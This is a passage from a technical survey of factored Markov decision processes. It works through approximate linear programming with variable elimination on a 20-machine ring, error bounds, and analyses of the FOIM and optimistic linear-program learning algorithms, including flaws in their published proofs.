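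The objective is now easy to compute, since it needs only the average of each h_j under α. Each machine is up in half of the states, so with equal weights on all states the objective is w_0 + (w_1 + … + w_20)/2. But the linear program still has 22 million constraints, each containing a sum over about a million next states.

### Back-projection

The sum over next states splits into one expectation per basis function,

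g_j(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s, a) h_j(s'),

which Guestrin and colleagues call the back-projection of h_j. The transition probability is a product over the variables. Variables outside the scope of h_j contribute factors that sum to 1 and drop out, so g_j depends only on the variables that influence the scope of h_j.

The back-projection for machine 8 is the probability that it will be up at the next step, which depends on machines 7 and 8 and on whether machine 8 is under repair. The back-projection of a basis function for the pair "machines 7 and 8 are both up" depends on machines 6, 7 and 8. It equals 0.475 × 0.95, or about 0.451, when machine 6 is down, the other two are up and there is no repair. Factored value iteration, the planner inside Szita and Lőrincz's polynomial-time learner, also uses back-projection.

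Every constraint now has the form

0 ≥ r(s, a) + Σ w_j [γ g_j(s, a) − h_j(s)],

in which each term is local. For the ring with γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is −0.1w_0 + f_1 + … + f_20, where f_i collects everything that concerns machine i. It contains the reward of 1/20 if the machine is up, minus w_i if it is up, plus 0.9w_i times its probability of being up at the next step. With a trial weight of 0.25 for each machine, f_i has these values when machine i is not under repair:

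| Own status | Left neighbour | f_i |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.0138 |
| up | down | −0.0931 |
| down | up | 0.0107 |
| down | down | 0.0054 |

### Eliminating one machine at a time

For a given action, all 2^20 constraints hold if the maximum of the right-hand side over all states is at most zero. Variable elimination finds this maximum one variable at a time.

Suppose the administrator repairs machine 1. Machine 8 appears only in f_8, which also involves machine 7, and in f_9, which also involves machine 9. The best status for machine 8 therefore depends only on those two neighbours:

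| Machine 7 | Machine 9 | f_8 + f_9 if machine 8 is up | f_8 + f_9 if machine 8 is down | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.0275 | −0.0824 | 0.0275 |
| up | down | 0.0244 | 0.0160 | 0.0244 |
| down | up | −0.0794 | −0.0878 | −0.0794 |
| down | down | −0.0824 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |

The last column is a new local function e of machines 7 and 9, which replaces f_8 and f_9. This leaves a ring of 19 machines in which machines 7 and 9 are neighbors, and the same step removes another machine. Repeating it leaves a single number, 0.379, which the sum reaches when machine 1 is down and all the others are up. The constraints for this action therefore require 0.1w_0 ≥ 0.379.

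This calculation assumes that the weights are already known. To find them, Guestrin and colleagues write the elimination steps into the linear program. They add an unknown u for each of the four values of e and require it to be at least as large as both candidates. When machines 7 and 9 are both up, for instance, the two inequalities are

u(up, up) ≥ f_8(up, up) + f_9(up, up),

u(up, up) ≥ f_8(up, down) + f_9(down, up),

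where the left neighbour's status comes first in each f. All the inequalities are linear, because each f is linear in the weights. The four combinations of neighbours give eight rows for the elimination of machine 8.

The new program allows exactly the same weights as the old one. If some weights satisfy the original constraints, setting every u equal to the maximum it stands for satisfies all the new rows. Conversely, if the new rows hold, then for any state, each u in the elimination is at least the sum of the terms it replaced, and the last u is at most 0.1w_0, so the original constraint for that state holds. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) contains a computer-checked proof that the construction is correct.

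Eighteen of the 20 eliminations produce eight inequalities each. The last two produce four and two, and one final inequality compares the result with the constant. This makes 151 inequalities per action, or 3,171 for all 21 actions, compared with 22 million in the original program. For 40 machines the number rises to 12,751, while the original program has 4.5 × 10^13. In very small problems the construction makes the program larger. For a ring of four machines, Guestrin and colleagues count 115 inequalities and 89 equations, compared with 80 constraints in the original program.

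The 20-machine program is simple enough to solve by hand, because the symmetry of the ring allows all machines to have the same weight. The solution is

V(s) ≈ 3.46 + 0.265 × (number of machines up).

No policy can therefore earn a total reward of more than about 8.75 from the state with all machines up. The total would be 10 if no machine ever failed.

A planner can also leave the large program as it is and use elimination to search for violated constraints. Schuurmans and Patrascu (2001) solve a small program with a few of the constraints, find a state whose constraint the solution violates, add that constraint and repeat. Deng and colleagues use the same kind of search in their optimistic version for unknown models.

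### The cost depends on the induced width

Eliminating a variable takes a number of rows that is exponential in the number of other variables it is tied to. The induced width is the largest number of these other variables in any one elimination. If each variable has K values and the induced width is b, one elimination needs at most K^(b+1) rows. The ring has induced width 2, however many machines there are.

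Basis functions that depend on more machines require more rows. If the basis contains functions of neighbouring pairs, each back-projection involves three consecutive machines. Eliminating machine 8 then links machines 6, 7, 9 and 10 and takes 32 rows instead of eight.

The order of elimination can greatly affect the number of rows. In a star network, where one server influences 19 other machines, eliminating the server first ties all 19 together and takes 2^20 rows, whereas eliminating an outer machine first involves only that machine and the server and takes four. Guestrin and colleagues therefore eliminate the server last. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but good heuristics exist. For some networks, even the best order takes too many rows. On a 20 by 20 grid of machines, the induced width is at least 20, so some elimination takes at least 2^21 rows, or about two million.

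The program as described has a separate block of rows for each action, which would be impractical for DORL's enlarged model of the ring with its 22 million actions. Elimination can avoid this by treating the parts of an action as further variables, provided each part affects few local terms. In DORL's model, if each basis function concerns a single machine, the target for machine 8 appears only in f_8. Maximizing over it takes one extra comparison per table row, and the planner never has to list the 2^20 combinations of targets. Guestrin and colleagues extended their planner in this direction, to teams of agents that act at the same time.

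### How close the solution is to the optimal values

If V* is itself a weighted sum of the basis functions, the program returns it exactly, because V* is the lowest function that satisfies the constraints. Otherwise the error depends on how well the basis can approximate V*. De Farias and Van Roy, in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, prove that if the basis includes a constant,

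average error of the solution ≤ 2/(1−γ) × smallest possible maximum error,

where the average is over states weighted by α, and the minimum on the right is over all choices of weights.

To see why, let V be the best approximation in the span of the basis, and let ε be its largest error. Applying the Bellman equation to V once gives at most V* + γε, which is at most V + (1+γ)ε, so V violates no constraint by more than (1+γ)ε. Adding a constant k to V raises the left side of each constraint by k and the right side by γk, so V + k satisfies every constraint when k = (1+γ)ε/(1−γ). This function is within ε + k = 2ε/(1−γ) of V*. The linear program finds the function with the smallest average error among those that satisfy the constraints, so its average error is also at most 2ε/(1−γ).

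With γ = 0.9, the factor is 20. If a basis can match V* to within 0.1 in every state, the average error is at most 2 on a value scale of 0 to 10. De Farias and Van Roy consider the bound too loose for large problems because it requires a good fit in every state, including states the system almost never enters.

Their main theorem replaces the constant by a positive function L, which should be large in undesirable states. L must be a weighted sum of the basis functions, and its expected next value, multiplied by γ, must never exceed βL(s) for some β below 1. They call L a Lyapunov function, after a similar tool in the theory of stability. The average error is then at most

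2/(1−β) × (average of L under α) × min over weights of max over s of |V*(s) − V(s)| / L(s).

Dividing by L reduces the influence of errors in the undesirable states, and setting L to a constant gives the simpler bound. In a network of queues, where L grows with the number of waiting jobs, de Farias and Van Roy show that all three quantities can stay bounded as the number of queues increases. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2009) presents a variant that does not require the basis to contain a suitable L and in effect optimizes over all such functions.

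A small average error in the values does not by itself guarantee a good policy. The agent acts greedily, choosing the action that looks best one step ahead according to V. De Farias and Van Roy also prove that its average loss is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average error over the states that this greedy policy visits. The planner should therefore give those states high weights α, but it must choose α before computing the policy that determines which states they are. De Farias and Van Roy suggest guessing the states from the structure of the problem, or solving the program several times and adjusting α.

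One can also check the quality of a solution after computing it. Let B be the largest gap, over all states, between V and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The greedy policy's value is then at most 2γB/(1−γ) below the optimal value from any starting state. Guestrin and colleagues compute B by variable elimination.

For the ring solution above, B is 1.02. Lowering the constant to balance positive and negative gaps reduces B to 0.51 without changing the policy. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most 9.2, which is almost useless when the largest possible value is 10. The largest gap occurs in the rare alternating pattern that also makes the ring's diameter so large.

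### Why the ring needs more than single-machine terms

The ring's optimal value function already fails to be a sum of local terms when two rewards remain. With discounted rewards, it is not a sum of single-machine terms either. The difficulty arises in back-projection. If machine 8 is up, having machine 7 up as well raises machine 8's chance of being up at the next step by 0.95 − 0.475 = 0.475. If machine 8 is down, having machine 7 up raises that chance by only 0.0475 − 0.0238 = 0.0237. Back-projection therefore turns a function of machine 8 alone into a function of machines 7 and 8 that is not a sum of single-machine functions.

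Suppose, nevertheless, that V* were a constant plus v for each machine that is up, with v above zero. (The weights would have to be equal by symmetry.) Consider states in which machines 1 and 2 are down, so that the best available repair always adds 0.9762 to the expected number of working machines. Now vary machines 10 and 11 and calculate

V(both up) + V(both down) − V(only 10 up) − V(only 11 up).

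This is zero for any sum of single-machine terms. But the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 0.9 × (0.475 − 0.0237) × v, or about 0.41v. The two sides are equal only if v is zero, which would mean that working machines have no value.

The restriction also affects decisions. If every working machine has the same value, the greedy policy maximizes the expected number of machines up at the next step. When only machines 7 and 8 are down, it repairs machine 8, which is less likely than machine 7 to recover unaided. Compared with repairing machine 7 first, this leaves an average of about 0.02 more machines up at the next step but about 0.18 fewer at the step after that, because machine 8 is likely to fail again while its neighbour, machine 7, is down. The next repair can narrow this gap by at most about 0.02. Basis functions for neighbouring pairs can represent this effect because they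 let the value of a working machine depend on its neighbour.

### Experiments

Guestrin and colleagues tested their planners on networks arranged as rings, stars and combinations of the two, with γ = 0.95. Besides the linear program, they used a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. Each estimate minimizes the largest Bellman gap for the current policy. This leads to stronger error bounds, but the method requires every action to affect only a few variables, so that the policy fits into a short list of rules. In a ring with a central server, the resulting policy was to repair the server if it was down and otherwise any other machine that was down.

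On a 359 MHz workstation, the running time of policy iteration grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines in a one-way ring. Doubling the number of machines multiplies the time by about eight but squares the number of states. The largest problems in the paper had more than 10^40 states.

The linear program was considerably faster than policy iteration. Even with basis functions for three consecutive machines, it took less time than policy iteration with single-machine functions, and it produced better policies. When both methods used single-machine functions, policy iteration produced slightly better policies for some ring sizes.

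The optimal values were available for comparison only in networks of up to ten machines, where policies tended to be better than the value estimates behind them:

| Network, solved by policy iteration | Basis | Error in values | Loss of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with up to six clients | single machines | 12% | none |
| One-way ring of eight machines | neighbouring pairs | about 10% | 6% |

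For larger networks, the paper reports the Bellman gap, which grew very slowly with the number of states. This is weaker evidence, because the bound on the loss is the gap multiplied by 2γ/(1−γ), which is 38 for γ = 0.95.

A comparison with Apricodd, a planner that groups states with similar values in a decision diagram, shows the advantage of using sums of local value functions. In one artificial problem, the optimal policy steps through all settings of n binary variables in binary counting order, and every state has a different value. Apricodd's running time grew exponentially with n, while the linear program found the optimal policy in polynomial time with n + 1 basis functions. In another problem, whose value function takes only n + 1 different values, both planners found the same policy and Apricodd was faster.

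These results depend on small induced width. When Guestrin and colleagues reversed the star, so that every outer machine could influence the server, the back-projection of a function of the server involved the entire network, and the tables grew exponentially. Because the server in this example listens to only one machine at a time, a version of the planner that stores rules such as "if the server is listening to machine 5, only machine 5 matters" remained polynomial.

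Sampling the constraints avoids the dependence on induced width but leaves some constraints unchecked. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, de Farias and Van Roy controlled a network of eight queues using quadratic basis functions and constraints from 5,000 sampled states. The resulting policy improved on the best of three standard scheduling rules by more than 10%.

### Choosing the basis

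The basis functions, which the user has to supply, limit how good the planner can be. Guestrin and colleagues recommend a basis that can represent the reward function and contains an indicator for each variable. They suggest next adding indicators for pairs of variables in which one influences the other. If the result is still poor, the user can look at the state with the largest Bellman gap to judge where another function might help. They acknowledge that no general method for choosing a good factored basis exists.

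With polynomially many local basis functions and actions, a small circuit can compute the greedy policy. Under Allender and colleagues' complexity assumption, no small circuit can compute a good policy for their Arthur–Merlin models, so every small set of local basis functions leads to a poor policy in those models.

Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of basis functions for general MDPs. Pakiman et al. (2020), in *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs*, draw the functions at random and prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, object that this approach can need more functions than there are states.

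Fathi and Lee instead solve the program, apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the solution, and add the result to the basis as a new function. This function satisfies all the constraints and is at least as close to V* in every state as the old solution, so the next solution cannot be worse. They prove that the procedure converges to V* if the program includes every state-action pair. For larger problems they sample the constraints, and each new function is still guaranteed to improve the solution on the sample.

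This method does not combine easily with variable elimination. The new function contains a maximum over actions, and in the ring the best repair depends on all 20 machines. After one round, the basis would include a function whose scope is the whole state, and elimination would no longer save any computation.

Recent planners for factored MDPs still mostly use simple, hand-chosen basis functions. *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense With Dynamic Threat Modeling* (2024) uses indicator functions to plan how a computer system should change its configuration to make attacks harder. *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (2025) considers populations of similar individuals, some of whom may be sick or travelling. Its basis functions are a constant and the terms of the reward function, and it computes back-projections for groups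 of interchangeable individuals instead of one person at a time.

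## FOIM: polynomial-time learning of an approximate solution

Approximate linear programming is a planning method for a known model. *Algorithm-Directed Exploration for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans, 2002) uses it in a learner, in place of the planner that DBN-E3 assumes but nobody can run efficiently. The uncertainty in the linear program's solution guides exploration, but Szita and Lőrincz note that this method has no formal performance bound.

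Their 2009 algorithm, FOIM ("factored optimistic initial model"), was meant to provide one, again with an approximate planner. The learner knows the scopes and the reward function, estimates the transition tables, and discounts future rewards.

### Optimism in the starting model

FOIM extends OIM, an algorithm for flat MDPs from *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008). An older way to encourage exploration is to start all value estimates very high and let experience lower them. This does not combine well with a learned model, because value iteration erases the starting values if it runs to convergence. OIM therefore puts the optimism into the model. It adds an imaginary "garden of Eden" state that gives a very large reward R_E at every step, and it starts its records as if every action had led there once from every state. Planning cannot remove this fake observation, which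 only real observations can outweigh.

FOIM does the same for each row of each local table. Every variable gets an extra value, Eden, which gives a reward of R_E per step, and every row starts with one fake observation of the variable taking that value. FOIM keeps separate rows for each action, so the ring of 20 machines starts with 1,680 fake observations. Suppose the learner then does nothing 19 times while machines 7 and 8 are both up, and machine 8 stays up 18 times. FOIM estimates that machine 8 will be up with probability 18/20, down with probability 1/20 and in Eden with probability 1/20.

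FOIM always takes the action that looks best in this model. After n real observations of a row, the chance of Eden is 1/(n+1), which adds a bonus of about γV_E/(n+1) to the action's value, where V_E = R_E/(1−γ) is the value of staying in Eden. The bonus is larger for rarely tried rows, so the agent tends to try them without a separate exploration rule. Unlike factored R-max, FOIM uses every observation immediately.

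The theory requires a very large R_E, of order m/((1−γ)⁴ε) for rewards of at most 1. For the ring with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, R_E is 200,000 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. V_E is then 2 million, and a row's bonus falls below 1 only after about 1.8 million observations.

Much smaller Eden rewards work in practice, at least for OIM. On RiverSwim, Szita and Lőrincz set the Eden reward to 2,000, a fifth of the largest real reward. Over 5,000 steps, OIM earned 3.20 million on average, compared with 3.01 million for R-max and 3.17 million for a form of interval estimation. On SixArms, a harder problem with six slot machines, OIM earned 10.0 million and R-max 2.8 million. The 2009 paper reports no experiments with FOIM.

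### Why ordinary value iteration can diverge

FOIM plans with factored value iteration, introduced by Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Factored Value Iteration Converges*. As in approximate linear programming, the value function is a weighted sum of local basis functions. Write it as Hw, where w is the list of weights and H has one row per state and one column per basis function. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is usually not such a sum, so a second matrix G must turn it back into weights:

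new w = G × max over a of (r_a + γP_a H w).

The standard choice for G is a least-squares fit, which can make the weights grow without limit. Suppose the approximation restricts the values of two states to w and 2w, both states always lead to the second one, and all rewards are zero. The true values are then zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 1.8w in both states. The least-squares fit to two equal targets sets the weight to 0.6 times the target, so each sweep multiplies w by 1.08.

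*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) traces this kind of divergence to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The Bellman step shrinks the largest error over all states, whereas the least-squares fit only avoids increasing the weighted average of squared errors. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors can also increase the largest value, contrary to what Szita and Lőrincz state. If four states must have values w, w, w and 2w and every target is 1, the best fit is w = 1, which gives the fourth state a value of 2. *Contraction-Aligned Analysis of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization with Weighted Lp-Norm* (2026) minimizes the gap in the Bellman equation directly, without projection.

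Factored value iteration keeps the projection but scales it down so that the absolute values of the entries in each row of HG sum to at most 1. In the two-state example, the fit is divided by 1.2, and the weight shrinks by 10% per sweep instead of growing. In general, the scaled projection cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions, and the Bellman step multiplies that difference by at most γ. The iteration therefore converges to a single fixed point v× from any starting weights.

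The distance from v× to the optimal values v* follows in two lines. Let T stand for the Bellman step, so that v* = Tv* and v× = HGTv×. Then

‖v× − v*‖∞ ≤ ‖HGTv× − HGTv*‖∞ + ‖HGv* − v*‖∞ ≤ γ‖v× − v*‖∞ + ‖HGv* − v*‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference over all states. Rearranging gives

‖v× − v*‖∞ ≤ ‖HGv* − v*‖∞ / (1−γ).

More sweeps do not reduce this error. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates a similar term for another form of projected value iteration and describes it as a fundamental property of the chosen function family.

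The iteration still has one equation per state, so the planner uses a uniform random sample of states. A sample of order (m²/ε²) log(m/δ) keeps every weight within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1, this is 240,000 states for 20 machines, and 1.1 million of the roughly 10^12 states for 40. The true constant is much larger early in learning, because it grows with the square of the largest weight and FOIM's weights start near V_E, but it remains polynomial. Unlike variable elimination, sampling does not require small induced width.

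### What the planner computes for the ring

FOIM builds G by averaging. In the simplest case, the basis functions are nonnegative and add up to 1 in every state. The new weight of a basis function is the average of the targets over all states, weighted by that function. The ring can use 40 such functions, two for each machine. One equals 1/20 when the machine is up and 0 when it is down, and the other does the reverse. The new weight for "machine 8 is up" is the average target over the states in which machine 8 is up.

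This averaging loses a lot of information, even about functions that the basis can represent exactly. For example, the fraction of machines that are up averages 0.525 over the states in which machine 8 is up and 0.475 over the others, so its projection ranges from 0.475 to 0.525 instead of from 0 to 1. A least-squares fit would have left the function unchanged.

Szita and Lőrincz give an interpretation of the method as exact value iteration in a small MDP with one state per basis function. In their version, the agent sees only which basis function is active. The match is exact only if the agent also sees the full state before acting, because factored value iteration picks the best action separately in each state. For the ring, the planner in effect solves a game in which, after each step, chance picks one machine, keeps its status and resets the other 19 by coin flips. Present repairs hardly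 matter in that game. With γ = 0.9, the fixed point is

V(s) ≈ 4.94 + 0.0026 × (number of machines up).

The linear program gave a weight of 0.265 per machine, about 100 times as large. It also gave an upper bound of 3.46 on the value of the state with all machines down, so the fixed point overestimates that value by more than 1.4.

The greedy policy is still the same as for the linear program's solution, because each value function gives every working machine the same positive value. Small sampling errors can break this agreement. The weights for a working machine and a broken one differ by only 0.052, so errors of 0.03 in each can make the broken machine look more valuable.

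### The theorem

The 2009 theorem counts mistakes relative to this fixed point. Let Q×(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a plus γ times the expected value of v× at the next state. A mistake is a step at which FOIM's expected future reward is more than ε below Q× for the current state and the action it takes. For rewards between 0 and 1, Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most of order

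m⁴ J A / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. Here J counts the rows per table for a single action, which is four in the ring. The computation per step is also polynomial. Szita and Lőrincz suggest starting the planner from the previous weights, since one observation changes the model very little and a few sweeps may be enough.

The proof follows the pattern of the R-max argument. The fake observations keep the planner's estimates from falling more than ε below the fixed point.

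The printed power of 1/(1−γ) is too low. Substituting the required R_E into the last step of the proof gives the fifth power, not the fourth. The proof also treats a row as known before its estimate is as accurate as the simulation lemma requires, and correcting this raises the power to the eleventh. For the ring with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression is 1.3 × 10¹¹ as printed and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ with both corrections. The lower bound for flat MDPs with samples on request contains only the third power, which Belomestny and colleagues attribute to the need to estimate SA/(1−γ) quantities to within (1−γ)ε.

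The benchmark in each guarantee matters more than the exponents in the bound. OIM's guarantee is relative to the optimal policy, because exact value iteration is computationally feasible in a flat MDP. FOIM's theorem guarantees only that it matches its planner's fixed point, and even this guarantee can fail.

### A machine that the learner stops repairing

In an example with a single machine, the agent has two actions, "idle" and "repair". When the machine is down, idling earns 0.1 and leaves it down, while repairing earns nothing and brings it up. When it is up, either action earns 1, and the machine then goes down. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to repair the machine whenever it is down.

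Now suppose the only basis function is a constant, so the planner must give both states the same value w. Averaging the Bellman equation over the two states gives w = (1 + 0.1)/2 + 0.9w, so w = 5.5. When the machine is down, idling looks worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.05 and repairing looks worth 4.95, so the greedy policy idles forever.

| | Machine down | Machine up |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 4.74 | 5.26 |
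| Planner's fixed point | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Actual value of the greedy policy | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The error bound holds. Both optimal values are within 0.26 of their average, 5, so the bound allows an error of 2.6, and the actual error is at most 0.76. But this modest error in the values leads to a policy that loses almost four-fifths of the achievable reward when the machine is down.

FOIM ends up with this policy. The Eden bonus makes it try repairs at first, but only while the bonus for repairing exceeds 0.1. This limits it to about 9V_E repairs, after which it idles forever. From then on its value is 1, while Q× for idling is 5.05. With ε = 1, every later step counts as a mistake, so the number of mistakes is infinite and the theorem is false as stated.

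The error is in a step of the proof that equates the planner's estimate for the learned model with the reward FOIM's policy would earn in that model. The two are equal with an exact planner, but factored value iteration can give a far higher estimate, as it does here. The rest of the proof still shows that the estimates stay optimistic relative to v× and that, on all but polynomially many steps, the agent is unlikely to meet poorly known rows, but it doesn't guarantee any particular reward.

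The planner's estimate does not converge to the fixed point either, although Szita and Lőrincz state that it does. Once FOIM stops repairing, it never visits the state where the machine is up again, so the fake observations in the rows for that state keep their remaining weight. The constant basis function spreads this leftover bonus to both states, and w settles near 6.5 instead of 5.5.

Adding one more basis function solves the problem in this example. With separate indicators for "up" and "down", the planner computes the optimal values exactly and FOIM learns to repair the machine. In larger MDPs, giving every state its own indicator would have the same effect, but the computation would again grow with the number of states.

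FOIM thus needs only polynomial computation without assuming a planner, but it has a proven guarantee on reward only if its planner's values are accurate. If v× is within η of v* everywhere, the greedy policy for v× loses at most 2γη/(1−γ). Combined with the planner's error bound, this limits the loss to 2γ/(1−γ)² times the projection error, or 180 times that error when γ = 0.9. Deng and colleagues later bounded regret against the optimal policy by assuming that the true value function lies in the span of the basis. This assumption would not ensure that FOIM's planner is accurate, because its averaging can distort even functions that the basis represents exactly.

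## The optimistic linear program of 2022: polynomial-time learning with a factored linear value function

FOIM runs in polynomial time but can settle on a poor policy because its planner only approximates the optimal values. In 2022, Deng and colleagues sought an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has a √T bound on regret against the true optimal policy. They keep the confidence sets of UCRL-Factored but replace its assumed planner with an optimistic version of the approximate linear program. They also assume that the optimal value function is exactly a weighted sum of known local functions. Their planner runs in polynomial time, but a step in the proof of the regret bound fails, and a small example shows that the bound itself can fail.

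### What the learner must know

The environment restarts every H steps. Deng and colleagues make these assumptions:

- At every step ℓ of an episode, the optimal value function is a weighted sum V_ℓ(s) = Σ w_{j,ℓ} h_j(s) of the same φ basis functions, each with a small scope. The weights may differ from step to step. The values of other policies need not have this form.
- The learner knows the basis functions and knows which current variables influence the variables in each scope.
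- The rewards are factored and observed term by term, as for UCRL-Factored.
- There are few actions, because the planner checks them one by one.
- The learner has an order for variable elimination with small induced width. It need not be the best order.
- The learner knows a bound W on the sum of the absolute weights at each step. No basis function exceeds G in absolute value.

The basis also contains a constant, as in approximate linear programming, and W must be large enough for the program to have a solution.

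### Estimating only the probabilities that the values need

Back-projection again splits the expected value of the next state into one term per basis function:

Σ P(s'|s, a) V(s') = Σ_j w_j Σ_v h_j(v) P_j(v | s[Pa_j], a).

Here v runs over the assignments of values to the scope of h_j, and Pa_j is the set of current variables that influence this scope. P_j is the marginal distribution of the next values in this scope. The learner never needs the joint distribution of the whole next state, so it keeps one table for each P_j.

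Suppose the basis for the ring of 20 machines contains a function of each neighbouring pair. For example, the next statuses of machines 7 and 8 depend on machines 6, 7 and 8 and on the action. The table for this pair has 8 × 21 = 168 rows with four probabilities each, and the tables for all 20 pairs have 3,360 rows in total.

These tables allow machines 7 and 8 to move dependently. If the two share a power supply, as in the earlier example, the pair's table records how often both stay up. Deng and colleagues call this larger class of models "factored state MDPs". It contains every ordinary factored MDP that meets their other conditions.

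The paper's example is a grid on which an agent must avoid objects that move at random. One variable per cell records whether an object is there. If a single object moves left or right with equal probability, each of the two neighbouring cells is occupied with probability 1/2. If the variables were independent, the object would be in both cells with probability 1/4 and in neither with probability 1/4. If the only reward is a penalty for collisions, and the agent can avoid collisions from every state, including those in which objects surround it, then the optimal value is zero everywhere, which any basis can represent.

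### The planner, step by step

At the start of each episode, the planner looks for weights that solve this program:

minimize Σ_s V_1(s), subject to

V_ℓ(s) ≥ R(s, a) + Σ_j w_{j,ℓ+1} Σ_v h_j(v) P_j(v | s[Pa_j], a)

for every step ℓ, state s and action a, and for every reward function R and set of marginals P_j in the confidence sets. Values after the last step are zero. With a constant and 20 single-machine functions, the ring with ten-step episodes has only 210 unknown weights. But it has about 220 million combinations of step, state and action, and each of them stands for infinitely many constraints, one per model.

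Since the right-hand side is largest for the most favourable model, the planner only has to check that model. It first finds the favourable rewards by adding the error allowance to the observed mean for each row of a reward table. These rewards do not depend on the weights, so the planner computes them once per episode and stores them.

The favourable marginals depend on the weights only through their signs. The best distribution in the confidence set is the one with the highest expected h_j if w_j is positive, and the lowest if w_j is negative. The planner therefore stores two distributions for each row and chooses between them by the sign of w_j. To compute each one, it sorts the possible next values by h_j, adds half the permitted L1 distance to the probability of the best value, and subtracts the same amount from the worst ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and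 colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse procedure, which finds the worst distribution.

Suppose that after 1,000 episodes the learner has 400 observations of machine 8 in one row, and that it stayed up with frequency 0.475. With single-machine functions and a failure probability of 5%, the permitted L1 distance is about 0.37. The planner uses a probability of 0.66 if machine 8's weight is positive and 0.29 if it is negative.

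Once the tables are fixed, the amount by which given weights violate the constraints is a sum of local functions of the state. For each step and action, variable elimination finds the state with the largest violation. If no violation is positive, the weights are acceptable. Otherwise, the planner returns the constraint violated at that state, which is a linear inequality that every solution must satisfy. A procedure that either accepts a point or returns such an inequality is called a separation oracle.

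Consider the last step of an episode in the ring. Let the optimistic reward be 0.06 for each working machine and 0.01 for each failed one, and let the trial value function be 0.1 plus 0.03 for each working machine. The violation is largest when all machines are up, since the optimistic reward is then 1.2 and the trial value only 0.7. The oracle therefore returns the inequality

w_0 + w_1 + … + w_20 ≥ 1.2.

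The ellipsoid method uses these inequalities to search for a solution. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain all acceptable weights and passes its centre to the oracle. If the oracle returns an inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid that violates it and encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid. Repeating this either finds acceptable weights or leaves too little volume to contain any. To minimize the objective, the planner adds an upper limit on it and lowers the limit by binary search.

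### Why optimism makes the search tractable

For any one model, the constraint is linear in the weights, so the weights that satisfy it form a half-space. The weights that satisfy it for every model form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex, as cutting-plane methods such as the ellipsoid method require.

A pessimistic planner, which plans for the worst model, can have a nonconvex feasible set. Suppose an action has zero reward and leads to one of two states, with values u_1 and u_2, but the learner does not know which. If V is the value of the current state, the optimistic constraints are V ≥ u_1 and V ≥ u_2, while the pessimistic constraint is V ≥ min(u_1, u_2). With V = 0, the pessimistic constraint holds when (u_1, u_2) is (0, 2) or (2, 0) but fails at their average, (1, 1).

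The same difficulty arises in flat MDPs. Suilen and colleagues report that the natural pessimistic version of the linear program is non-convex, while the optimistic version leads to tractable linear programs. Value iteration nevertheless solves the usual pessimistic problems in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2022) note in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes*. They also give the first convex program for these problems, which approximates the solution to any desired accuracy but has very large coefficients in its constraints.

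With independent variables, an optimistic planner still has a convex set to search, because the constraint is linear in the weights for each fixed product of factor probabilities. The difficulty is that the oracle must now find the product that violates the constraint most, which means maximizing a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. Deng and colleagues build on an earlier planner by Delgado and colleagues, which is pessimistic and uses products of factor probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that planners of this kind give no formal bound on the performance of the policy they find.

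Deng and colleagues avoid these products by giving each basis function its own table. The optimistic tables may contradict one another. For example, the table for machines 7 and 8 and the table for machines 8 and 9 can imply different probabilities for machine 8, and the planner may use different probabilities at different steps. Allowing these inconsistencies only enlarges the set of models, so the planner becomes more optimistic and its values stay above the true ones.

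### Running time

The ellipsoid method proves that the planner is polynomial, but newer cutting methods need fewer calls to the oracle. With Hφ unknown weights, the number of calls is of order Hφ, up to logarithms. Each call checks all actions. With m variables of K values and induced width b, Deng and colleagues give a total time per episode of order

HAJφ + A(HmK^b)^2.5 · Hφ + (Hφ)³,

again up to logarithms, where J bounds the number of scope values in a table. They call b the "width" and define it as the longest path between two variables in the network, which is a slip. The longest path in the ring has 19 links, but the elimination cost depends on the induced width, which is 2.

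The exponent 2.5 comes from solving a small linear program inside every oracle call. This program is unnecessary because the weights are fixed during a call, so each unknown in the elimination is the largest of a few known numbers. For the ring with single-machine functions, a call then takes about 32,000 comparisons. With W = 10, after 1,000 episodes, the planner makes about 3,500 calls, ignoring constants. Including the cutting method's own work, this takes a few hundred million operations per episode, compared with more than 10^12 with the inner linear programs.

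### The stated regret bound

Theorem 3 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret is at most

30φHWG √(TJ(J log 2 + log(2NζT²/δ))),

where N is the total number of table rows and ζ the number of variables that influence a scope. Up to logarithms, this is φHWG·J√T. The number of basis functions φ replaces the number of variables in the bound for UCRL-Factored, and WG limits the size of the values. WG can be much larger than any actual value. If two basis functions are nearly equal, representing a small difference may take large weights of opposite sign.

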